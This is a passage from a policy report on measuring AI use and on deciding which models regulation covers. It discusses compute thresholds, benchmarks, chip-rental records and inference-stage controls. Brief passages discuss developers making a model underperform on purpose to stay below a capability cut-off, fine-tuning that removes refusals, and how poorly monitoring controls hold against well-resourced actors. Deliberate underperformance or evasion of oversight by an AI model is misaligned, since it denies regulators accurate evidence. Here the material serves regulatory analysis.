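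The largest providers are harder to compare because they may publish different units. Chatterji and colleagues counted about 2.6 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025, or 78 billion a month. If each message used 1,000 tokens, including the reply and any earlier conversation the model reread, the monthly total would be 78 trillion tokens. At 5,000 tokens per message, it would be 390 trillion, which exceeds the two gateways' combined total from more than a year later. Both estimates exclude business plans, OpenAI's API and other companies' chatbots.

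The gateways may therefore handle only a small part of all AI use. The investor Tunguz still describes open models as a fraction of overall inference, despite their growth on OpenRouter. Suppose gateways carry 10% of hosted tokens and open-weight models have 60% of that traffic, but only 10% of the traffic elsewhere. Their share of all hosted tokens would be:

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%

A gateway's customers are mostly software teams, and Clubic notes that they choose the service partly because it makes switching models easy. In Vercel's data, three quarters of the teams using a model had moved to another within a month of its peak use. Li and colleagues found less switching on AI Ping, where customers kept using older versions after newer ones came out. They suggest that a company may have little reason to replace a model it has thoroughly tested for one application. Vercel's data are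 therefore a better guide to what quick adopters do than to how fast a hospital or bank will change models.

What a gateway's figures measure can also change over time. By autumn 2026, nearly a third of requests on Vercel's gateway went to "decision models", which classify or choose among options instead of writing text. A request to sort an email into one of five folders counts the same as one to write a computer program. Adding the gateway's figures to those of OpenAI or DeepSeek would also count some requests twice, because a request that passes through the gateway to either company appears in both records.

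### Counting Hugging Face downloads

Download counts are the main public evidence of model use outside hosted services, but they can be misleading. A company can download a model once, copy it to 500 servers and answer millions of requests a day. Another company's automated tests can download a small model 100 times a day without anyone using it. After a year, the first company would have one download and the second 36,500.

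Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, track about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. They count every request for a model's files as a download, including automated requests. For the period up to July 2025, they received historical data from Hugging Face and removed spikes with a filter based on 2.5 times the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the daily counts. If that middle half ran from 8,000 to 12,000 downloads, the filter in its usual form would flag any day above 22,000 (12,000 plus 2.5 times 4,000).

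This kind of filter catches a sudden burst but not a test system that downloads the same model every day. From August 2025, Lambert and Brand also add new downloads without filtering them, so some later growth may come from spikes they would previously have removed. They find that cumulative downloads rose sixfold in the year to March 2026, from 339 million to 2.04 billion. Elsewhere, the report puts the total for the models it tracks at more than 3 billion, but its three regional totals add up to 2.04 billion.

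Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025, just before the change in method, but the change probably does not explain the result. By March 2026 Chinese models led by 1.15 billion downloads to 723 million, and their share of newly published fine-tuned versions had also risen.

Longpre and colleagues use stricter rules and cover more kinds of AI model, including image generators. Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face, which gave them access to internal records. They count at most one download per user per day and exclude models with fewer than 200 total downloads. The remaining 851,000 of the platform's 1.88 million models account for 97.6% of downloads.

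Under the daily limit, the test system in the example would count 365 times a year instead of 36,500, but the company with 500 servers would still count once. Removing duplicates therefore reduces the overcount but doesn't correct the undercount.

The researchers also found a suspiciously high number of downloads for models from before 2023. Software often loads these models automatically. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads a small, old model called OPT-125M whenever its developers test a change. For many of their results, the researchers therefore count only downloads of models that were less than a year old at the time.

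This one-year rule also excludes some real use. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, and its 72-billion-parameter version was still among the most requested models on AI Ping in the last quarter of 2025. A company that downloaded that version in November 2025 to run it locally would not count under the rule.

| Counting rule | Lambert and Brand | Longpre and colleagues | Error that remains |
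|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated downloads | All count; spikes removed until July 2025 | One per user per day | Regular automated downloads still count |
| Old models | Count | Often excluded after one year | Old models either inflate the total or lose genuine users |
| One copy on many servers | One download | One download | Large deployments look tiny |
| Downloads from other sites | Do not count | Do not count | Some use leaves no trace on Hugging Face |

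Researchers must also decide whom to credit with downloads of a repackaged model. In Longpre and colleagues' data, the lmstudio-community account had the largest share of downloads among models created in the year to August 2025, at 16.4%. The account repackages other developers' models for LM Studio, a program for running them on a personal computer. DeepSeek's own account had 9.6%, and Qwen's had 4.6%. The high share for lmstudio-community is some of the best public evidence that local use is substantial, but it doesn't show how often people open the program or what they ask the models.

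### Do the imperfect measures agree?

Lambert and Brand accept that downloads are not the same as active use, but they reply that all the available usage data are "strongly correlated" with downloads and show the same trends. If so, the errors may matter little for comparing countries or tracking the direction of change.

The evidence for national trends is fairly good. Chinese models gained on American ones in downloads, new fine-tuned versions and OpenRouter traffic. Chinese models' share of tokens among the leading open models on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to more than 70% in 14 months.

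The measures agree less well on individual companies. Qwen had 942 million downloads by March 2026, far more than DeepSeek, but Aubakirova and colleagues recorded 14.4 trillion tokens for DeepSeek's models and 5.6 trillion for Qwen's. Meta's Llama models fell from 37% of OpenRouter's traffic to leading open models to zero during 2025, but they had 476 million cumulative downloads by March 2026 and still served as the base for about a tenth of new fine-tuned versions.

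Model size probably explains much of this difference. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track, and many can run on a good personal computer. DeepSeek's main models have hundreds of billions of parameters, so most customers pay a host to run them. Ranking by downloads therefore favours models that people can run themselves, and ranking by gateway tokens does the reverse.

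Lambert and Brand try to correct for size by comparing each model's downloads with those of similarly sized models at the same age. On this measure, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had about 17 to 20 times the expected number of downloads, while DeepSeek V3.2 had fewer than expected. But DeepSeek had 31% of OpenRouter's traffic to leading open models in January 2026. Even after correcting for size, download counts can understate the use of a model that most people access through a host.

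The agreement on trends is also weak evidence about the amount of local use, because neither gateway tokens nor downloads include the requests people make to a model on their own computers. If the average downloaded copy answered ten times as many requests this year as last year, both measures could stay the same.

### What unknown local use leaves open

Once duplicate requests are removed, providers' and hosts' records give a minimum for total AI use but no maximum, because they omit local use. Suppose the records contain 100 units of use, 30 of them on open-weight models. With no local use, the open-weight share would be 30%. Another 20 units of local use, all on open-weight models, would raise the share to 42% (50 of 120), and 100 local units would raise it to 65% (130 of 200). Determining which figure is closest requires an independent estimate of local use, such as one from surveys.

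Download counts are not a reliable measure of how much open-weight models are used, since a sixfold rise in downloads need not mean a sixfold rise in use. Even without the EU's lighter rules for open-source models, better documentation from developers would help little, because developers do not have records of that use.

Local use also limits what provider reports can reveal about misuse. Suppose 1,000 people use a provider's chatbot for fraud, and the provider bans 400 of them. If 300 of those switch to a local model, the number of people using the provider's service for fraud falls by 40%, but the number using any AI for fraud falls by only 10%. A person running a model at home has no account to suspend and can use fine-tuning to remove the model's refusals. But AT&T and Digital Realty chose open models for ordinary commercial reasons, so growth in local use is not evidence of growing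 misuse.

Missing local use also makes conclusions about work uncertain. Suppose providers record 1,000 work conversations in an occupation and classify 500 of them as automation, while another 500 conversations take place on companies' own computers. The true share of automation could be anywhere from 33%, if none of the local conversations involve automation, to 67%, if all of them do. The recorded share of 50% could be too low or too high, because companies may prefer local models for large automated jobs, where the cost per token matters most, or for employees' private questions about confidential documents.

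## Other ways to decide which models and developers are covered

Legislators can keep training compute as the trigger and change the threshold. They can also use other criteria, such as a model's test scores, its developer's spending, or chip suppliers' records. Article 51 of the AI Act already allows the Commission to amend the compute threshold and to classify models by capabilities it has evaluated with "indicators and benchmarks", so the EU could adopt some of these measures without a new law.

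### Raising or lowering the threshold

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They think the current threshold also covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. At 10^26 FLOP, the presumption would no longer cover Llama 3.1 405B. It would also no longer cover GPT-4.5 if Epoch AI's estimate of that model's compute is right.

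By contrast, as more efficient training reduces the compute needed for a given capability, a regulator has to lower the threshold to keep covering models that have it. The lower threshold would also cover many old, weak models unless the law excluded them by date.

One reason to set a higher threshold is the regulator's workload, since each model above it may need an expert assessment. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. An office staffed for 20 assessments a year could cope with the low figure but not the high one. Another reason is that a capability may become less dangerous once people learn to defend against it, for example by using the same models to find and repair weaknesses in software.

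Erben and colleagues would move the threshold to keep pace with the leading models. When models trained with less compute later reach the same capabilities, the Commission would use its power to designate them individually. This keeps the workload manageable, but it depends on someone noticing those models. The new threshold would also soon be out of date. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, already more than the 10 to 20 they have in mind, although some of the 30 will be old by then.

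### Thresholds that move

A legislature could avoid choosing a new number each time by tying the threshold to the largest known training run. Erben and colleagues consider setting it one order of magnitude lower:

threshold = largest known training run ÷ 10

If the threshold were one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, and that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If a competitor then trained a model with 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A company planning a run of 10^26 FLOP would be above the threshold before its competitor's announcement and below it afterwards. A leading developer could also influence its rivals' duties by choosing when to disclose a large run. Basing the threshold on the overall trend in frontier training compute would make it less sensitive to any single announcement.

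A relative threshold also rises as the largest runs grow, so it can stop covering dangers it once covered. Suppose that each year the largest runs use five times as much compute, while a given capability needs a third as much. After two years, the threshold is 25 times higher and the capability takes a ninth of the compute. A model with that capability could then be trained with 1/225 of the threshold compute.

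Another option is to review the threshold twice a year. Training compute at the frontier grows four- to fivefold annually, so each review would have to allow for compute having roughly doubled since the last one. Training usually takes two to six months, so the threshold could change during a run. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest publishing expected ranges in advance, though they acknowledge that developers may time their runs around a predictable schedule.

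The study's summary recommends twice-yearly reviews, but its body leans towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert office. Such an office could respond faster to a breakthrough and would build expertise. It would also cost more, and companies could face new duties at short notice.

As computation gets cheaper, the amount of compute needed to reach a cost threshold rises without any review. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a post in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, recounts that later versions of California's vetoed SB 1047 added a training-cost threshold of $100 million to the threshold of 10^26 operations. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If computation per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year, it would buy about 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP five years later.

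That increase is much slower than the recent growth of the largest runs, so a cost test would still cover more companies over time. Companies can also disagree about whether salaries and failed experiments belong in the cost of a model. Erben and colleagues therefore see little advantage in a cost test over counting operations.

Ball's more basic objection to all of these thresholds is that no single number can follow both falling computing prices and improving methods. Cheaper computation pushes legislators to raise the threshold to spare small companies, but better methods soon give small models the abilities of large ones. He points out that 18 months after GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on important benchmarks.

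### From test scores to a cut-off

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring method. In another study for the JRC, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) combined several benchmarks into one measure of general capability. They tested the method on 33 models using four benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions with ten options), GPQA-diamond (difficult science questions), MATH-level-5 (the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark) and HumanEval (programming exercises).

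They begin with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They subtract the column's average from each score, then divide by a measure of the column's spread. This puts all four benchmarks on the same scale, so a benchmark with widely spread scores does not dominate the result.

Next they apply principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varies most across models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so a single combination captures much of the variation, 69% in this table. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret this combination as general capability. To calculate it from raw scores between 0 and 1, a regulator would multiply the MMLU-Pro score by 2.60, GPQA-diamond by 3.27, MATH-level-5 by 2.30 and HumanEval by 1.98, then add the results and subtract 5.25.

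The last step is to choose a reference model and use its score as the cut-off. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o, whose score is 0.99, as an illustration. The table below shows some of their results beside the compute estimates from earlier sections.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Combined score | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
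| o3-mini | 79% | 66% | 95% | 97% | 3.11 | Probably below 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 55% | 66% | 88% | 1.83 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 44% | 48% | 90% | 0.99 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73% | 36% | 45% | 83% | 0.52 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50% | 7% | 27% | 23% | −2.66 | About 4.1 × 10^24 |

DeepSeek-V3 is below the EU's compute threshold, but its test scores are well above the capability cut-off, while Llama 3.1 405B is above the compute threshold but scores below the cut-off.

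The choice of reference model matters as much as the statistics. Nine of the 33 models score at least as high as GPT-4o. If the cut-off were o1-preview's score of 2.79, only o1-preview and o3-mini would qualify. Hobbhahn and colleagues considered o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference by July 2025 but left the decision to the regulator.

To save money, they propose testing in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The others would take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, and only those that did well enough would go on to HumanEval and two harder benchmarks in which the model works as a software agent. As a rough limit, each benchmark should cost at most $1,000 to run and take one skilled person at most three days, so all six would cost at most $6,000 and take at most 18 working days per model.

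Hobbhahn and colleagues propose updating the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so they expect the cut-off to rise as those models improve. A model could therefore drop out of the strictest class without becoming less dangerous, just as it could under a relative compute threshold.

### When test scores mislead

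DeepSeek-R1's result is an error. R1 ranks third from last, behind a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 2023, even though it shares its base with DeepSeek-V3. It kept running out of tokens before it answered, so it failed questions it might have solved. Researchers call this failure to bring out a model's ability under-elicitation.

The proposed stages would make such an error worse. R1's score of 50% on MMLU-Pro is below the 65% needed to continue, so a regulator following the procedure would have stopped there. Another suspicious entry gives the same small Llama 2 model 73% on MATH-level-5, well above GPT-4o's 48%. Hobbhahn and colleagues filled some gaps in the table with estimated scores, which may be the reason. They describe the table as a demonstration with known faults and call for a much more rigorous version in practice.

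A benchmark also stops being useful when the best models answer nearly everything correctly. A perfect result on all four benchmarks gives a combined score of 4.90, and the formula cannot distinguish between models that reach it. In early 2025, o3-mini already scored 97% on HumanEval and 95% on MATH-level-5. Under Hobbhahn and colleagues' schedule, the set would have been due for at least two revisions between its publication in October 2025 and December 2026.

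Hobbhahn and colleagues would replace a benchmark once the three best models come within one percentage point of its maximum. This rule can fail when a benchmark contains faulty questions. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a model that gets every question right scores only 95%, so the benchmark would not be replaced. They chose MMLU-Pro partly because the original MMLU contained incorrect answers, and they warn that GPQA-diamond may include some unanswerable questions. They would let the regulator lower the assumed maximum, but someone has to find the faulty questions first.

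Contamination has the opposite effect. If a model's training data included the questions and answers, the model may repeat them, and its score will overstate its ability on new problems. Secret questions reduce this risk, but providers cannot use them to assess their own models. A regulator could keep a secret set for spot checks and let providers use public benchmarks.

A developer might also make a model underperform to stay below the cut-off. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect the risk to the developer's commercial reputation to discourage this, since customers look at the same benchmarks. That deterrent does not apply to a model kept inside the company. If the regulator gets a much better result with the methods the developer claimed to use, the regulator's result would count.

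Their method is fairly stable. Removing any one of the four benchmarks changed the order of about 4% of the pairs of models. But the order of a single pair can matter if a legal cut-off falls between the two models. Mistral Large scored 0.94 and GPT-4o scored 0.99, and Mistral Large would have closed the gap with a GPQA-diamond score 1.6 percentage points higher. On a benchmark of 200 questions, a score of 42% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so chance could easily decide whether such a model falls above or below the cut-off.

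### Adding tests for specific dangers

General capability is still a proxy for danger. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, argues that a model of average ability may still help with a cyberattack, while a very capable one may pose little danger. He proposes two triggers for the EU's strictest class: general capability and results on safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful abilities and behaviour. These benchmarks would cover four risks from the EU's code of practice: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over the model.

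Safety tests can be expensive, so Vanschoren would start with cheap tests of general capability and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that reached a minimum capability, raised concerns in those checks, or were meant for sensitive fields such as medicine would get the full safety tests.

Checking capability first weakens the case for a separate safety trigger. A modest model with unusual knowledge of dangerous biology could fall short of the minimum capability, so it would not be given the safety test designed to find that knowledge. Vanschoren also does not settle whether a model must meet both triggers or only one. Requiring both would exclude the modest but dangerous model that he uses to justify safety tests.

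Vanschoren considered the cybersecurity tests available in 2025 fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control were at an early stage. A survey he cites lists 144 sets of safety questions, many of which cover only a narrow problem. Language models wrote many of the questions, which can make them unreliable. On AI Luminate, a broader benchmark that covers 12 kinds of hazard, many models failed more than 10% of the time. He also wants human experts to attack the models, because a fixed list of questions cannot anticipate every form of misuse.

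A safety score applies only to the version of a model that was tested. Since fine-tuning can remove an open-weight model's refusals, a regulator needs to know what the model can do without them.

### Regulating the developer

A law could instead cover companies and impose duties on everything they develop. Ball wrote in his newsletter that the basic aim of Executive Order 14110 was to make OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta talk to the federal government, and that a compute threshold was an acceptable stand-in for the models those companies would soon train. Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan later argued for regulating developers in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.

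Such a rule could be based on a company's annual spending on AI research and development. If the threshold were $1 billion, a company that spent more would have to assess the risks of all its AI work, including small models, models it never releases and methods it is still testing. OpenAI was projected to spend about $9 billion on research computing in 2025, so the rule would have covered it that year even though its new flagship model, GPT-5, probably used less training compute than the previous one.

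Many accounting disputes would matter less if coverage depended on the developer rather than on each model's compute. If one company owned both a teacher model and its student, a regulator would not need to decide how much of the teacher's compute to count toward the student's. The company also could not escape its duties by stopping a training run at 9 × 10^25 operations. California, New York and Illinois already partly take this approach by reserving their heavier duties for developers with high revenue, but those duties apply only to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

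The main difficulty with a spending threshold is that it can miss small firms with capable models. A company with an annual budget of $300 million could afford several training runs of 10^26 FLOP, at roughly $35 million each, and stay far below a $1 billion threshold. Lowering the threshold to $100 million would cover that company, but might also cover large firms that spend that much on harmless uses of AI, such as forecasting grocery demand.

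Companies that modify open-weight models are even less likely to be covered. Suppose a developer above the threshold publishes a model, and a start-up spends $2 million making it better at finding weaknesses in software. The law covers the original developer, which no longer controls the start-up's copy, but not the start-up, which knows what has changed. A lower threshold would not help much, because it would also cover thousands of other companies that spend $2 million on AI.

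A developer-based rule therefore works best for risks that arise inside large laboratories, such as the theft of model weights or the misuse of an unreleased model. It needs a separate trigger for capabilities that have already spread. Spending figures can also be disputed. A company could book some of its research as product development, although the auditors who check its accounts for investors could also check how it classifies this spending.

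### Records held by computing companies

Most of these measures rely on information from the developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to verify declared training compute. Billing records from companies that rent out chips could supply some of the missing evidence.

Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim that would have computing companies add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. A warning set at half that amount would come at about 35 million. The companies would not need to see customers' data or code.

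Chip-hours do not show whether the customer was training a model, serving one to users or simulating the weather. Software can help tell these jobs apart by their use of electricity, network connections and chips. Ansari cites one experiment in which such software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody had systematically tested how well this works when a customer tries to disguise the job.

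The records are also scattered across suppliers, so a customer who divided the 69 million chip-hours equally among four companies would use about 17 million at each and set off no warning. Ball objects that if an identity check is tied to a compute threshold, anyone who wants to avoid the check knows how small to make each part. He wrote in 2024, when it was unclear whether developers could split one run among data centres with different owners. A company that trains on its own chips has no supplier with hourly records.

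Chips that count their own operations would cover both cases. Nvidia's H100 already has such counters, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and they do not resist tampering. Ansari reports an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work had started in December 2026, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

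For now, rental records are most useful for large runs on rented chips. They provide almost no information about fine-tuning, which may take a millionth of the compute, and they cannot show what the finished model can do.

### Controls while a model is in use

A regulator can also act at the inference stage, when people use the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 mechanisms for this. Six monitor use, for example by counting tokens or linking requests to an account. Seven help verify the provider's claims, and seven restrict use, for example by filtering answers, limiting the number of requests or suspending an account.

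Ansari found that for 15 of the 20 mechanisms, a large provider already runs the underlying technology. The evidence comes from documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Of the other five, two need further engineering, two need research and one is speculative.

Not all of the 15 are finished regulatory tools. Providers count tokens for billing, but a regulator would still need common definitions, access to the figures and a way to confirm that they are complete. Providers also publish the results of capability tests, but none offers cryptographic proof that it ran the tests as described.

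The mechanisms are rated much lower when the people involved do not cooperate. Ansari rated 13 of the 20 adequate against users with few resources, six against those with moderate resources and three against the most capable users. If the organisation running the model is uncooperative and has the resources of a state, three mechanisms offer partial protection and the other 17 are inadequate, because nearly all of them depend on that organisation to report honestly and leave the controls switched on.

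Fine-tuning can weaken controls inside a model, such as its training to refuse certain requests. Controls outside the model, such as account checks, can remain in place while it runs on a provider's servers, but a copy on someone's own computer has no shared monitoring.

All these ratings are one researcher's judgements. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms for readiness, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Using the second person's ratings for those two would have lowered the count from 15 to 13. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. Both values are imprecise because they are based on only seven cases.

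### Comparing the measures

The answers below assume that developers and providers cooperate.

| Measure | Known before release? | Covers open weights? | Survives fine-tuning? | Can outsiders check it? | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold, fixed or moving | Yes, usually before training | Yes, if the run is large enough | Poorly; small additions can change a model a lot | Partly, from chip rental records | Yes |
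| Capability benchmarks | Only once a trained version exists | Yes; anyone can test the weights | Yes, if somebody tests the new version | Yes for open models; closed ones require access | Yes for question sets; agent tests cost more |
| Safety benchmarks | Only once a trained version exists | Yes, but users can remove safeguards | Only with new tests | Partly; some tests need experts or secret questions | Expensive if applied to every model |
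| Developer's size or spending | Yes | Only models from large developers | Not when another company does it | Partly, from audited accounts | Yes; few companies qualify |
| Computing companies' records | Yes, during training | Only training on rented chips | No; most fine-tuning is too small to stand out | By a regulator with legal access | Yes; most of the data already exist |
| Controls at the inference stage | No | Only copies that a provider hosts | Controls outside the model can | Mostly not; the provider reports on itself | Largely; much of the technology is in use |
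| Compute threshold, then capability tests | Compute before training, scores afterwards | Only above the threshold | Only if a new version qualifies for tests | Partly | Yes; fewer models need tests |

Compute gives early notice and test scores give better evidence, so combining them seems natural. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, of which 20 are dangerous. A compute threshold selects 40 models, including 10 of the dangerous ones. A full set of tests flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones.

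| Rule | Models that take the full tests | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold alone | 0 | 10 of 20 | 30 |
| Tests for every model | 200 | 18 of 20 | 18 |
| Compute threshold, then tests | 40 | 9 of 20 | 3 |

Using compute to choose which models to test cuts the number of full tests by four fifths and spares most harmless models. But it misses 11 dangerous models, more than the compute threshold or the tests would miss alone, because the law covers only models that exceed the threshold and then fail the tests.

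The regulator could add a second way of selecting models. Suppose it runs one cheap benchmark on the 160 models below the compute threshold and selects another 40, including eight of the remaining dangerous ones. The full tests would then cover 80 models and find about 16 of the 20 dangerous ones. This could bring in a model such as o4-mini, which is strong but was probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

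Compute would still be useful because it can be estimated before a model is trained. Erben and colleagues propose that a provider notify the regulator when it has allocated the chips, when training ends and when the model is final. The first notice would let the regulator choose tests and find experts while the model was still training. If a model was covered only because of its score on the cheap benchmark, the regulator could not start preparing until a trained version existed.

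## Other ways to measure how AI is used

A provider's records cover only its customers, so they cannot show how many people avoid AI or run a model on their own computers. Surveys sample a whole population, such as all adults or all firms in a country. Other methods include tracking volunteers' conversations, estimating visits to chatbot websites, and searching the internet for servers that run models.

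| Method | Population | What it observes | Main bias | Can local open-weight use appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population survey | Adults in a country | Whether, how often and why people use AI | People forget or do not recognise some use | Yes, if a question asks about it |
| Worker survey | Employed people | Tasks for which they use AI | Workers may hide use their employer forbids | Yes, but many may not know where a model runs |
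| Firm survey | Businesses | Use that the firm knows about | The person answering may not know what colleagues do | Yes, if a question asks about it |
| Donated conversations | Volunteers who use one product | What people wrote and when | Volunteers differ from other users | No |
| Browser panel | Volunteers who install an extension | Websites they visit | Volunteers differ, and apps are missing | Rarely |
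| Web traffic | Visitors to selected websites | Estimated number of visitors | Errors in the traffic company's own panel | No |
| Network scan | Servers that answer on the public internet | Model software and installed models | Badly protected servers are over-represented | Yes, but not on private machines |

### Asking people

According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 49% of US adults use AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% use them daily. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults from its American Trends Panel in February 2026 and presents the results as representative of all US adults. The margin of error is 1.6 percentage points, according to KSYL's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, a news story about the survey.

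The other 51%, who do not use chatbots, do not appear in any chatbot company's records. In Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026), 83% of these non-users gave lack of interest as a reason and 79% were concerned about what would happen to their personal information. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) compares relying on platform data to studying the effects of smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes.

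Parikh and colleagues use a different national survey of 1,163 adults, in which 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Imagining the Digital Future (2025), a research centre at Elon University, found that 52% used large language models. Both surveys date from 2025, before Pew's. The three surveys asked about generative AI, language models and chatbots respectively, so the decline in their figures over time does not show that AI use fell.

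Changing the wording of a survey question can also distort the trend in one organisation's results. Pew's figure for ChatGPT use rose from 34% in 2025 to 44% in 2026. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) explains that the earlier surveys asked only people who had heard of ChatGPT whether they had ever used it, while the 2026 question also covered other chatbots. The ten-point rise therefore reflects both growth in use and an unknown effect of the new question.

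Survey answers also depend on what people think "AI" means. In Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), 29% of respondents named chatbots as the first technology that came to mind, and 8% named robots or science fiction. 60% said they read the AI summaries above search results. At least 11% of adults must read these summaries without using chatbots, and some of them might tell an interviewer that they never use AI.

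Readers also need to know which group a percentage describes. Pew found that 42% of all adults use chatbots to search for information, which is equivalent to about 86% of chatbot users. The KSYL story incorrectly reports the 42% as a share of chatbot users.

Surveys can correct for people who use several products. Pew found that 49% of adults use a chatbot, but the shares using each of the seven brands it asked about add up to 116%. The average user uses about 2.4 of these brands, so adding the companies' user counts would give more than twice the actual number of users.

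Pew's list of brands does not include models that people run themselves. Imagining the Digital Future gave "an open source LLM" as an example in its question, so people who run models locally could answer yes, but the result does not separate them from ChatGPT users.

A survey of ordinary size could estimate how many adults run AI models at home if it included a separate question about it. If 1% of adults did, a survey as large as Pew's would include about 51 of them, and the margin of error would be roughly 0.3 percentage points. A bigger problem would be people misunderstanding the question. If 1% of everyone else wrongly answered yes, perhaps because they had installed the ChatGPT app on their computer, the estimate would double to about 2%.

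### Asking workers and firms

Pew found that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work. This figure counts someone who drafts one email a week with a chatbot the same as someone who uses one all day. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis asks workers which tasks they use AI for, which comes closer to measuring how much they use it. Suppose 100 workers each have ten regular tasks, and 38 of the workers use AI for two of theirs. Then 38% of workers use AI, but only 7.6% of tasks involve it.

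Worker surveys can also detect AI use that employers do not know about. For example, an accountant who pastes figures into a personal chatbot account might report it in a survey that promises anonymity. But the accountant may not know whether the assistant in the company's software sends requests to OpenAI or to an open-weight model on the company's own servers. Questions about where the model runs should go in a survey of firms, where someone responsible for computing can answer them.

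The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. In November 2025 it broadened the question from use in producing goods or services to use in any business function. Under the new wording, a bakery that uses a chatbot only to write its advertisements counts as using AI.

Suppose that out of 1,000 firms, 100 use AI to produce what they sell and another 70 use it only for marketing, bookkeeping or recruitment. The old question would give an adoption rate of 10% and the new one 17%, even if no firm had changed how it used AI. The new question is broader and so better measures whether firms use AI at all, though the old one may be more useful for measuring changes in production. A chart that joins the two series without a break is misleading.

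Firm surveys usually give lower figures than worker surveys partly because most firms are small. For example, if nine of 90 firms with five employees each and eight of ten firms with 500 employees each use AI, the adoption rate is 17% of firms. But those 17 firms employ 4,045 of the 5,450 workers, or 74%. A regulator interested in jobs would probably want the second percentage.

### Following volunteers' conversations

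Surveys depend on people's memory and do not record what they wrote. In a data donation study, volunteers give researchers their conversation histories. The researchers can then classify the text themselves and link it to each person's reported age or sex.

Rutgers University has the largest such panel in this group of studies. In its State of the Prompt project, 73,852 people in the United States agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations, about 52 per adult over the year.

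The results depend heavily on whether conversations or people are counted. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations, but 49% of the people had at least one conversation with health as a main or secondary subject. In Pew's survey, 20% of all adults, or about 41% of chatbot users, said they used chatbots for medical advice. The definitions differ, but two independent methods indicate that asking about health is common among users, which is easy to miss from the 10.2% alone.

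The panel is opt-in, so its size does not make it representative. The researchers warn that it does not necessarily represent all American users, according to Al Jadeed's *40 مليون رسالة.. ماذا يسأل الناس ChatGPT؟*, an Arabic news report. Suppose the people who declined to join produce half of all conversations and ask about health twice as often as those who joined. The true share of conversations about health would then be 15.3%, not the panel's 10.2%, and recruiting another 70,000 volunteers of the same kind would not correct the error.

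How researchers recruit and pay volunteers also affects who takes part. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam and colleagues (2026) recruited about 300 people through an online research service and required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. These rules suit a study of how habits develop but exclude light users. Participants received $2 for a survey and $5 for their conversations, plus small payments for other files.

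*How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) covers 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people, dating from December 2022 to February 2026. The researchers recruited participants through Clickworker, a website for small paid tasks. Work accounted for 18.5% of the Indian conversations, below the 27% of messages that Chatterji and colleagues reported for ChatGPT worldwide. The difference is poor evidence that Indians use ChatGPT less for work, because many participants were students or gig workers and few had salaried office jobs.

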